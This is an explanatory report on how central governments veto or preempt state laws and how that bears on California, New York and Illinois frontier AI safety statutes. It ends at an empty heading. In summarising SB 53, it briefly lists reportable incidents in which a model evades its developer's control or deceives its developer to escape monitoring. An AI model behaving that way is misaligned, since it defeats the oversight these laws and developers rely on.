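# Federal power to veto or override state laws, and what it means for state AI regulation

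## State AI laws and the ways a central government can stop them

A federation is a country whose constitution divides lawmaking power between a central government and states, provinces or Länder (the German states). The central, or federal, government is called the Commonwealth in Australia and the Bund in Germany. In a few federations, the central government can cancel a state law it opposes. More often, it has to pass an overriding law of its own or persuade a court that the state has violated the constitution.

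California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws for the companies that train the most powerful AI models. The US federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate these models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Whether it can block such laws depends on legal rules that are mostly much older than AI.

### How a federation divides power

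Federal constitutions divide power mainly by subject. Some subjects, such as currency, usually belong to the central government alone. Both levels may legislate on others, under what are called concurrent powers. No list covers every subject, so a constitution must also assign the remaining ones. These residual powers belong to the states in the United States, Australia and Germany, and to the central government in Canada and India.

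Most conflicts arise over concurrent powers, because two otherwise valid laws can apply to the same company at the same time. The US Constitution lists the powers of Congress but has no list of concurrent powers. Courts have long let states legislate on many of the same subjects as Congress, provided the state laws do not interfere with federal law.

None of these constitutions mentions artificial intelligence, so the power to pass an AI law depends on what the law does. If a company trains a chatbot in Texas, runs it on servers in Virginia and sells it in every state, that is commerce among the states, which the Commerce Clause of the US Constitution lets Congress regulate. If a swindler uses the chatbot to empty a Californian's bank account, or the company fires an engineer for reporting a danger, the case also involves fraud or employment, which states ordinarily regulate.

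California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first of the three state safety laws, involves both state and national matters. *CA SB53* (2025), a record from the legislative tracker LegiScan, shows that the bill adds chapters to the state's business and labor codes. But the dangers it addresses include nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, which any national government will regard as its own concern.

### What the state laws require

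In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a pared-back successor to SB 1047, which he had vetoed the year before (law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies or people that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning (archived full text, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

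The statute's main concept is catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to be of a particular kind:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
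- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses in-house. California lets the company choose its own danger thresholds and countermeasures, but the company breaks the law if it does not follow its framework. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Each new model also requires a shorter transparency report, in which large developers summarise their risk assessments.

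All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These incidents are death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

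Only the state Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, and only large developers face them. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that could owe it, so publicity may well do more than the fines to make companies comply.

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as California's, and a developer that follows that standard then satisfies the state's reporting rules too. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body, or to the extent that federal law preempts (displaces) it. The preemption clause changes little, since a court would reach the same result without it. The act also overrides any city or county rule adopted since January 1, 2025 that deals specifically with how frontier developers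 manage catastrophic risk, much as a federal statute could override California's law.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely resembles the Californian law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the first version and uses California's thresholds and definitions almost word for word.

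The New York act differs from SB 53 in some ways that could matter in a dispute with the federal government. It bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless the developer has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and paid its share of the office's costs. The office can make rules and may consider further reporting duties. The act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no such territorial clause.

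Illinois followed in July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that it goes significantly further than California's and New York's laws by requiring a yearly independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text of the act, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole act if that standard requires audits at least as demanding, while California and New York accept federal compliance only for incident reports.

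The table compares the three laws. The Illinois start dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the Illinois penalties come from a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendment March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
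| In force | January 1, 2026 (most provisions) | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

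In early December 2026, only California's law is in force, but the three laws may still determine what developers do nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national compliance standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as everywhere else. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, at George Washington University, also expects many of these companies to follow the strictest common standard.

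California has continued to pass AI laws. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that the bills would create separate rules for California while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements.

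Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November his administration published recommendations that go well beyond SB 53. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists baseline standards set by the state, independent testing from training through deployment, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These proposals are not yet binding. If they became law, conflict with federal policy would become more likely, because ordering a company to shut down a model interferes with its business far more than asking it for documents.

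As of late October 2026, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, listed the same three states as having frontier AI laws. CSIS also points to similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Colorado, Minnesota and other states have other kinds of AI laws, which this report discusses later, along with the lawsuits over state AI regulation.

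### The test law

The three statutes are similar enough to give us a simple test case. Suppose a state passes a law that requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, with civil penalties for failing to do either. This is a simplified version of SB 53, without the audits and registration that other states have added. Nothing in it is specific to California, and a legislature in New South Wales or Bavaria could pass the same text.

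Each later section applies its mechanism to this test law. A mechanism may override some of the law's duties and not others. For instance, a federal statute about incident reports might displace the state's reporting rule but leave the duty to publish a framework in force.

### Veto and preemption

A "veto", in the strict sense used here, is a central government's power to cancel a state law, or stop it from taking effect, by its own decision and without passing a law on the subject. In everyday speech, the word can mean any way of blocking a law. Newsom's rejection of SB 1047 was not a veto in the strict sense, because he was a governor refusing a bill from his own state's legislature. Preemption occurs when a valid federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Australian lawyers call this "inconsistency". A veto and preemption differ in who decides, when, whether there has to be a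 federal law on the subject, and what happens to the state law.

A veto is normally a political decision by the national executive, and ministers can stop a state law because they think it unwise. Preemption involves more people, because the national legislature has to pass a statute and, if the state disputes its effect, a court has to decide whether the two laws conflict. A company that objects to the state law can often bring that case without waiting for the federal government.

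Vetoes also differ from preemption in timing. A central government uses a veto around the time a state law is enacted. Under reservation, a state bill cannot become law until the central government approves it. Under disallowance, the central government cancels an act that has already passed. Preemption can apply at any time. Congress can displace a state law that is decades old, and an existing federal statute can override a new state law from its first day.

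The most important difference for AI is probably that preemption requires a valid federal law, so the central government needs both the constitutional power to pass one and the votes. With a veto, it could cancel the test law without having an AI policy of its own. Whether Congress has the power to forbid state AI rules without replacing them is a harder question, covered in its own section.

A veto ends a state law, and the state legislature has to start again if it still wants one. A preempted law in the United States or Australia stays on the books but has no force to the extent that it conflicts with the federal statute, and it can operate again if the national legislature repeals that statute. German law generally treats the displaced state law as void. A veto would therefore remove the whole test law, whereas preemption might suspend one duty for a few years and leave the others in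 force.

### The legal routes

Central governments have five main ways to stop a state law, though not every federation has all of them. The United States, for example, has no federal veto.

- By direct veto, the central government cancels a state law or withholds the approval that a state bill needs.
- By statute, the national legislature passes a law that displaces the state's.
- On the constitution alone, a court strikes down a state law that no federal statute touches.
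- By executive and agency action, a president, ministry or regulator turns existing powers against state laws, as when President Donald Trump directed federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge certain state AI laws, an order that Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes.
- By conditions on federal money, the central government pays only those states whose laws meet its terms.

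## Vetoes in the strict sense, from Madison's proposal to Canada and India

The United States has no federal veto over state laws because the delegates who wrote its Constitution rejected one, although James Madison, one of the document's main architects, thought the new government would fail without it. Canada and India wrote a veto into their constitutions, and Australia's federal government had one over its self-governing territories until 2011. The European Commission can reject some national rules in a similar way, as a later section explains. A veto's effect depends heavily on its details, especially how long the central government has to decide and whether a court can review its decision.

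### Madison's negative

Madison's model was British. The charters of the American colonies barred their assemblies from passing laws "repugnant", or contrary, to the laws of England. The Board of Trade and the Privy Council, the monarch's body of advisers, checked colonial acts against that standard, and the Council could disallow any that failed. *Colonial Virginia*, a note in the *Virginia Law Review*, cites a count of 8,563 acts sent for review and 469 disallowed, or about one in eighteen. The colonists also resented the delays. In the Declaration of Independence, they accused George III of suspending urgent colonial laws until he could approve them, and then neglecting them.

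Madison wanted to revive this power and give it to the new national government. In a letter of April 16, 1787, *James Madison to George Washington*, he proposed a "negative", the period's word for a veto, "in all cases whatsoever" on state legislation. Without it, he argued, the states would evade every power the constitution gave the national government on paper, and would go on violating treaties and passing spiteful laws against each other. He also hoped the national government would act as a neutral umpire within each state, where a majority could abuse a minority. His example was paper money. Several states had issued it, and debtors could use it to repay their creditors in notes of falling value. Madison thought the states' representatives in Congress would never have agreed to issue paper money.

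The Constitutional Convention met in Philadelphia that May, with delegates voting by state. They began with a narrower version of the veto, which would let the national legislature cancel state laws it thought violated the articles of union. According to The Founders' Constitution's *Records of the Federal Convention*, they accepted this on May 31 without debate. On June 8, Charles Pinckney of South Carolina moved to extend the veto to every state law that Congress judged "improper". Madison seconded him, arguing that any attempt to list the veto's proper uses would only start new disputes, and that the alternative was force, which a distant state with sympathetic neighbours could probably resist.

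Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts replied that Congress could use such a power to "enslave the States", starting with their militias. Gunning Bedford of Delaware calculated that his state would have about one ninetieth of the votes in Congress, while Pennsylvania and Virginia would together have a third. He also asked whether urgent state laws would have to wait while they travelled seven or eight hundred miles to people who might be incapable of judging them. Madison conceded that this was a real difficulty. He suggested that someone with federal authority in each state could give temporary assent, and that the Senate could review the laws. Pinckney's motion lost by seven states to three, with Delaware divided.

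On July 17 the delegates rejected the narrower version too, again by seven to three. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania argued that the veto was unnecessary, because courts would set aside any state law that deserved one, and Congress could repeal the law by statute if they did not. Roger Sherman of Connecticut objected in principle, because a veto implied that a state law contrary to the union was valid until vetoed. Madison answered that a bad law could do damage before Congress repealed it or the courts set it aside, and that state judges depended too much on their legislatures to be trusted to strike down such laws.

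Immediately after the vote, the delegates adopted without dissent a resolution by Luther Martin of Maryland, who opposed the negative. It made federal statutes and treaties supreme and bound state judges to apply them. This resolution became the Supremacy Clause, the basis for preemption. Pinckney proposed a veto again on August 23, which would have required a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress, but the delegates voted six states to five against sending the proposal to a committee.

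Thomas Jefferson, who was in Paris, had reached a view similar to Morris's. LaCroix, in *What If Madison Had Won?* (2011), quotes Jefferson's complaint that the plan would "mend a small hole by covering the whole garment". He wrote that perhaps one state act in a hundred concerned the whole confederation, and that for those an appeal from the state courts to a federal court would be enough.

Madison was not persuaded, and in October he set out his case against relying on courts in another letter, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He argued that it was easier to prevent a law than to declare it void afterwards, that people injured by a law might be unable to afford an appeal against a state, and that a state willing to defy Congress might also defy a judge. The cost of litigation matters less in a dispute over frontier AI, since the developers are rich. But his point about timing still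 holds, because a developer may have to obey a state law for years before a court decides whether it is valid.

LaCroix, a legal historian, argues that preemption differs from Madison's veto in substance. Congress can preempt a state law only by using one of its listed powers, such as the power over interstate commerce. The veto would have been a listed power itself, so Congress could have used it to cancel state laws on subjects it had no authority to regulate. Madison left few details of how the veto would operate, so nobody knows how long Congress could have stayed silent before its silence counted as approval. LaCroix suspects that frequent vetoes would have provoked the states into resistance and weakened the union decades before the Civil War. This is speculation, but Canada, which did adopt a veto, had a milder version of the same conflict.

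### Canada: reservation and disallowance

On June 18, 1787, Alexander Hamilton proposed that the national government appoint every state's governor, who could veto the state's laws. The Convention did not take up the proposal. Eighty years later, Canada's founders adopted a similar arrangement and added a second veto for the federal cabinet.

The rules are in the Constitution Act, 1867. The act first sets out how the British government could control Canadian federal laws. Section 90, in the Government of Canada's *The Constitution Acts, 1867 to 1982*, then applies the same rules to the provinces, with the federal government in London's place and a limit of one year instead of two. For a provincial bill, the procedure is as follows:

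1. The bill passes the provincial legislature and goes to the lieutenant governor, whom the federal government appoints.
2. The lieutenant governor assents to the bill, withholds assent, or reserves it for the federal government.
3. A reserved bill has no force unless the Governor General, the monarch's representative in Ottawa, approves it within a year. The Governor General acts on the advice of the federal cabinet.
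4. If the lieutenant governor assents, the bill becomes law and a copy goes to Ottawa. The cabinet then has one year from receiving the copy to disallow the act.

Disallowance annuls the act from the day the government announces it, so it does not undo what happened while the act was in force.

Canada's constitution does not limit the reasons for a veto. In 1868 the federal cabinet settled on a procedure in which the Minister of Justice reviewed every provincial act and reported on the doubtful ones. Arthur Berriedale Keith's *Responsible government in the Dominions* lists the grounds for objection: an act might be wholly or partly unconstitutional, clash with federal law on a concurrent subject, or affect the interests of the country generally. The last ground could cover almost anything, and Keith found that Ottawa used it to supervise the provinces very closely.

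Federal cabinets disallowed 112 provincial acts, the great majority before 1911. John A. Macdonald, the first prime minister, used the power freely, and in 1887 five provincial premiers met in Quebec City and asked for it to be abolished. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Reservation and Disallowance* explains that later prime ministers began refusing to disallow an act if the courts could decide whether it lay within provincial powers. This practice moved Canada towards the arrangement the Americans had voted for, in which courts decide whether a state law is valid.

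By 1937 the federal power to disallow provincial acts seemed nearly obsolete. In *Disallowance of Provincial Acts, Reservation of Provincial Bills, and Refusal of Assent*, written in 1938, Forsey noted that Ottawa had not used the power since 1924, and quoted the Minister of Justice, Ernest Lapointe, who had remarked in March 1937 on its long disuse. Five months after Lapointe's remark, the same government disallowed three Alberta acts.

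Alberta had elected a government committed to Social Credit, a movement that wanted to take control of credit from the banks and pay citizens a dividend. The disallowed acts would have required banks and their employees to hold provincial licences, and stopped unlicensed employees from bringing cases in court. The legislature responded with three new bills to tax banks, regulate credit again and force newspapers to print government statements. The lieutenant governor received the bills on October 5, 1937, and reserved them all (Maugham, 1938, *Attorney-general Of Alberta v. Attorney-general Of Canada*).

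The federal government then asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether the bills were valid and whether the two veto powers still existed. The Court found all three bills beyond Alberta's powers. It also held that both veto powers survived and that disallowance had no legal limit apart from the deadline. Alberta got permission to appeal the ruling on the vetoes to the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court. But the appeal was withdrawn in June 1938, according to a notice in the Supreme Court of Canada's reports, so the 1938 ruling still stands.

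Ottawa disallowed several more Alberta acts over the next few years. The last, in 1943, banned the sale of land to "enemy aliens" and to Hutterites, members of a communal Christian farming sect. The federal cabinet objected because the province was legislating on enemy aliens, a federal matter, not because the act was discriminatory. The last reservation came in 1961, when Saskatchewan's lieutenant governor held back a bill on mineral contracts without consulting Ottawa. The federal cabinet, apparently embarrassed, approved the bill. Lieutenant governors have reserved about 70 bills in total.

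Some argue that the power of disallowance has lapsed through disuse. They point to constitutional conventions, the unwritten political rules that govern much of Canadian public life, such as the rule that the Governor General follows the cabinet's advice. If federal governments have avoided disallowance for eighty years because they believe using it would be wrong, the argument goes, then a convention forbids it. The constitution's text and the 1938 ruling support the view that the power survives. Canadian courts recognise conventions but do not enforce them against the written constitution, and in 1981 the Supreme Court described both powers as open in law although they had fallen into disuse. Both powers also remained through later attempts at reform. The Victoria Charter, a package of amendments that would have abolished them, failed in 1971, and the sweeping changes of 1982 left them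 in place.

The legal argument that the disallowance power survives seems much stronger than the argument against it. A court would probably uphold a disallowance today, and the obstacle is political. In 2018, opponents of an Ontario law that cut Toronto's city council nearly in half called for disallowance, but the federal government did not act. The Centre for Constitutional Studies considers any future use extremely unlikely, except perhaps to stop a province from seceding illegally.

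### India: reserving a bill for the President

India's federal government still uses its veto over state laws. The President of India, who acts on the advice of the federal government (called the Union), appoints each state's governor. Under Article 200 of the constitution, a governor who receives a bill can assent to it, withhold assent, or reserve it for the President. If the governor returns a bill and the state legislature passes it again, the governor may not withhold assent. Reservation is stronger because, under Article 201, the President can refuse a reserved bill and the state legislature cannot override the refusal by passing the bill again.

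Indian states sometimes want their bills reserved for the President. On subjects in the constitution's concurrent list, a Union law normally prevails over a conflicting state law. Under Article 254(2), however, a state law that was reserved for the President and received assent prevails within that state over an earlier Union law, although Parliament can still override it later. The Union can therefore use the same procedure to block a state law or to protect it from preemption.

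Neither Article 200 nor Article 201 sets a deadline for the first decision. In Tamil Nadu, a southern state whose government was at odds with the Union's, the governor delayed a series of bills, then reserved ten of them after the legislature passed them again. The state sued. On April 8, 2025, two judges of the Supreme Court of India ruled against the governor and set time limits. The Deccan Herald reported that a governor had three months to withhold assent or reserve a bill against the state government's advice, and one month to assent to a bill presented a second time. The judges also gave the President three months to decide on reserved bills, according to Newslaundry's *No timeline, but Governors can’t sit on Bills indefinitely, says Supreme Court* (2025).

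The judges went further and treated the ten delayed bills as having received assent. They relied on Article 142, which lets the Supreme Court make any order needed to do "complete justice" in a case. "Deemed assent" would have removed most of a governor's reason to delay, because a bill ignored for long enough might become law.

In May, President Droupadi Murmu responded by sending the Court 14 questions under Article 143, which lets the President request an advisory opinion. Five judges answered unanimously on November 20, 2025. They held that courts cannot set timelines for governors or the President and cannot deem a bill approved. In a passage quoted by The Wire, they wrote that fixed deadlines would be contrary to "the elasticity that the constitution has preserved".

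The opinion did limit governors in two ways that help the states. A governor has only three options, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Governor and President’s powers*, and cannot block a bill by withholding assent without returning it to the legislature. *Timelines Can't Be Fixed For Governors/President For Bills' Assent* (Bakshi, 2025) reports that, after a prolonged delay, a court can also issue a limited direction telling the governor to decide. But the court cannot tell the governor what to decide, so the governor can still reserve the bill.

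How much of the April judgment still stands is less clear. The Leaflet's *No timelines for Governor/President to act on Bills for assent* reported that the five judges had overruled it. Supreme Court Observer reported more narrowly that the opinion called the earlier findings on Article 200 erroneous. An advisory opinion does not decide an appeal, so the ten Tamil Nadu laws are in a different position from the judgment's general rules, which Indian courts are very unlikely to apply again.

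Critics on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2025) argue that the opinion enables a de facto Union veto. This seems right to me only for reserved bills, where Article 201 already provided an explicit veto.

Since the opinion, the Union can leave a reserved bill unanswered without the risk that a court will turn it into law, and it never has to defend a refusal in public.

### Australia's veto over its territories

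Australia has six states and two self-governing mainland territories, the Northern Territory and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which contains Canberra. Each territory has an elected legislature much like a state's, but one created by an ordinary federal statute. Section 122 of the constitution lets the federal Parliament make laws for the territories on any subject.

Parliament used that power in 1997 against the Northern Territory's voluntary euthanasia law, one of the first in the world. The federal Euthanasia Laws Act removed the territories' power to legalise the practice, and the Northern Territory's law stopped operating. In the terms used here, the Act was an overriding statute, which had to pass both houses, although Australians often call it a veto.

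Australia's federal government used a true veto in 2006, against an Australian Capital Territory (ACT) law creating civil unions for couples of any sex. Section 35 of the ACT's self-government act allowed the Governor-General, on the federal government's advice, to disallow all or part of an ACT law within six months, as a speaker explained in the territory's assembly that year (ACT Hansard, 2006). The federal government objected that the law equated civil unions with marriage, and found the territory's amendments insufficient, according to the Star Observer's *ACT civil unions overruled*. The Governor-General approved the disallowance on the morning of June 13, and it took effect at midnight. Parliament did not have to vote. A speaker in 2009 said this was the only time the power had been used against an Australian territory (ACT Hansard, 2009).

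It was also the last. A bill by Senator Bob Brown, leader of the Greens, became the Parliament of Australia's *Territories Self-Government Legislation Amendment (Disallowance and Amendment of Laws) Act 2011* (2011), which abolished the executive's power to disallow laws in both territories. In 2022 Parliament repealed the 1997 ban, so the territories could legislate on assisted dying again. Neither reform changed section 122, so Parliament can still override any territory law, but only by statute.

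Australia's federal government never had a veto over state laws. The states were separate colonies before federation, and the federal constitution preserved their constitutions and lawmaking powers. Its provisions on reservation and disallowance cover federal laws, which the monarch could once cancel from London. Britain also kept some control over state laws until the Australia Acts of 1986. The federal government cannot act through the state governors, as the Canadian and Indian governments can through theirs, because the monarch appoints each governor on the advice of that state's premier.

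### The test law under each veto

Suppose Ontario passed the test law, which requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The lieutenant governor would almost certainly assent, and the federal cabinet would then have a year to disallow the act. The cabinet would not legally need a reason, but it could argue that AI safety affects the interests of the whole country. A frontier developer could lobby for disallowance but could not sue for it. If the cabinet acted after eight months, both duties would end on the day of the announcement, but frameworks already published would remain public. Ontario could pass the law again, as Alberta tried to do in 1937. All this is lawful but very improbable, and a federal government that disliked the law would more likely pass its own.

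In an Indian state such as Karnataka, home to much of the country's technology industry, the bill could fail before it took effect. The governor could reserve it, and the Union could then refuse assent or never answer. Karnataka might even ask for reservation, because presidential assent could protect the state's reporting rule if it conflicted with the Union's Information Technology Act of 2000, under which companies must already report cyber incidents. But assent protects state laws only on concurrent subjects. It would not protect this one if a court decided that the law was really about communications, which the constitution leaves to the Union alone.

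The test law would not face a veto if the ACT passed it, but the federal Parliament could still cancel all or part of it. Under section 122, Parliament would not have to show that AI safety is a federal subject. If New South Wales passed the same text, Parliament would have to base an overriding law on one of its listed powers, as Congress must to displace a California law.

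## How a federal statute overrides state law in the United States

Federal statutes often don't make clear how much state law they displace, so courts have to decide. A developer can ask a federal judge to stop a state from enforcing its law, or it can break the law and argue preemption as a defence when the state sues for penalties. Either way, the judge first asks whether Congress had the power to pass the federal statute, then whether it displaces the state law.

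### Congress's power over AI development

Under the Commerce Clause, Congress may regulate commerce "among the several States". The Supreme Court reads this as covering the channels of interstate commerce (such as highways), the people and goods that move through them, and any economic activity that substantially affects interstate commerce. The power over economic activity reaches furthest. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Court upheld a penalty on an Ohio farmer who grew more wheat than his federal quota allowed, even though he meant to use much of it on his own farm. The Court reasoned that the wheat of all such farmers together could affect the national price, even if his alone could not. It reasoned the same way in 2005 about cannabis that patients grew at home under California law.

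The Supreme Court has set limits on Congress's power over interstate commerce. In 1995 it struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun is not an economic activity, and in 2012 it held that the Commerce Clause does not let Congress make people buy health insurance. Neither limit would protect a frontier AI developer from federal regulation, because it runs a commercial business across state lines. Even a model that a company used only in-house would probably fall within Congress's power, because it could write software or design products for a national market.

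In a separate opinion in the Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas took a narrower view of Congress's power over commerce. He argued that "commerce" means buying, selling and bartering across state lines, and does not include manufacturing. On that reading, Congress could regulate the sale of access to a model but perhaps not the model's training. No other justice joined him, and the Court has upheld federal regulation of manufacturers since the 1930s. Congress can therefore almost certainly regulate AI development, provided it regulates the developers and does not give orders to state legislatures, which the anti-commandeering rule forbids.

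### The Supremacy Clause

Article VI of the Constitution makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", so they prevail over any conflicting state law or constitution. But there must be a federal law for the state law to conflict with.

The Supreme Court enforced this requirement in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016 a Taliban operative working for a military contractor set off a bomb at an American base in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted him, was permanently injured and sued the contractor, Fluor, for negligent supervision under South Carolina law. An appeals court threw out the suit because it thought the federal interest in running a war displaced state law. The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. Justice Thomas wrote that no constitutional provision or statute preempted the suit, and that the military had neither ordered nor authorised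 the conduct Hencely complained of. The federal government's war powers did not by themselves bar every lawsuit connected with a war.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh. He argued that the Constitution gives only the federal government the power to wage war, so state tort law, which lets victims seek damages for civil wrongs such as negligence, cannot intrude on combat operations. The federal government could make a similar argument about AI and national security.

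The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) describes several kinds of preemption that courts look for when applying a federal statute. In express preemption, the statute explicitly displaces state law. In field preemption, federal law occupies the whole subject. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both laws ("impossibility") or when the state law would frustrate what Congress set out to achieve ("obstacle" preemption).

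### Express preemption and savings clauses

A court normally starts with the words of the federal statute. In *Durnell*, John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about twenty years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him more than $1 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, so the Supreme Court had to compare the two sets of requirements:

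1. Missouri's requirement came from a jury verdict, not from a statute. The Court counted it anyway, because tort law sets a standard that the label has to meet.
2. The federal requirement came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and Monsanto had to use the approved label until the agency changed it.
3. Missouri law therefore demanded a warning that the federally required label did not contain, and the statute preempted Durnell's claim.

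The vote was seven to two. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented, arguing that the federal statute itself forbids a label that omits a necessary warning. In her view, Missouri was enforcing the same duty, and the EPA's approval of a label did not create a separate duty. Most lower courts had reached the same conclusion. The majority thought she compared the two laws so generally that the preemption clause would have no effect.

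*Durnell* applied an existing test, since the Court had read a nearly identical clause on medical devices the same way in 2008. The decision still strengthens a company's position wherever a federal agency has reviewed and approved the exact thing a state wants changed. But the preemption extends only as far as the clause. In 2005 the Court let farmers sue over a pesticide that they said damaged their crops, because the EPA had not reviewed whether the product worked. A state may also ban Roundup altogether, because the clause covers only labels and packaging.

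Many statutes pair an express preemption clause with a savings clause, which preserves certain kinds of state law. A 1994 statute, for example, preempts state laws related to the prices, routes and services of trucking companies and brokers, but preserves the states' authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles". Shawn Montgomery, the plaintiff in the Supreme Court case *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), lost a leg when a truck veered off course in Illinois and hit his stopped vehicle. He sued the broker that had arranged the shipment, alleging that it had negligently hired a trucking company with a poor safety rating.

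All nine justices agreed that the savings clause protected his claim, because choosing a trucking company concerns the trucks that will carry the goods. They rejected the broker's argument that letting him sue would leave little of the rule in place, since state laws on prices or routes that had nothing to do with safety would still be preempted. Kavanaugh, joined by Alito, thought the case was closer than the Court's opinion suggested, because a phrase like "with respect to" can have a broader or narrower meaning depending on context.

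The same drafting choices would determine the effect of a federal AI statute. A savings clause for state "safety" laws might preserve the whole test law. A clause for laws "of general applicability" would preserve ordinary fraud and negligence law, but not a statute aimed at frontier developers. The proposed Great American AI Act uses the "general applicability" wording, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal group that favours free markets.

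### Floors and ceilings

A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states be stricter. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more. A federal ceiling stops states from adding requirements, as the pesticide statute does for labels. Suppose Congress required developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. If the rule were a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. If it were a ceiling, New York could not enforce that deadline, and California could keep its own 15-day deadline only if the federal statute allowed duplicate state rules.

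Congress can state which of the two it intends. When it does not, a court has to infer its intent from the purpose of the federal scheme. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) therefore treats a federal ceiling as one form of obstacle preemption.

### Field preemption

Federal law occupies a field when it regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room, or when the federal interest clearly dominates. A state law within the field fails even if it matches federal law. In 2010 Arizona made it a state crime for foreigners not to carry the registration papers that federal law already required. The Supreme Court struck down that provision in *Arizona v. United States* (2012) because Congress had built a complete system for registering foreigners and had left the states no part in it.

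A field that federal law occupies exclusively can be narrower than it looks. *Federal Law as Law of the Land*, published on LegiSource by the Colorado legislature's legal office, describes immigration law as such a field. But in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court let Kansas prosecute unauthorised workers who had put other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms.

Nuclear safety is probably the closest precedent for AI safety. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that the federal government occupied the field of nuclear safety, so a state could not block a plant because it thought the plant dangerous. But the Court upheld California's law because it accepted the state's economic reason, which was that plants with nowhere to send their waste might have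 to shut down and leave customers with the cost.

This is discouraging for a state that wants to regulate the safety of frontier models, because if Congress ever occupied that field, safety would be the one reason the state could not give. But the nuclear field rests on a licensing system in which nobody may operate a reactor without a federal licence, and federal inspectors enforce detailed safety rules throughout the plant's life. Frontier AI developers are not subject to any comparable system.

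### Impossibility and obstacle preemption

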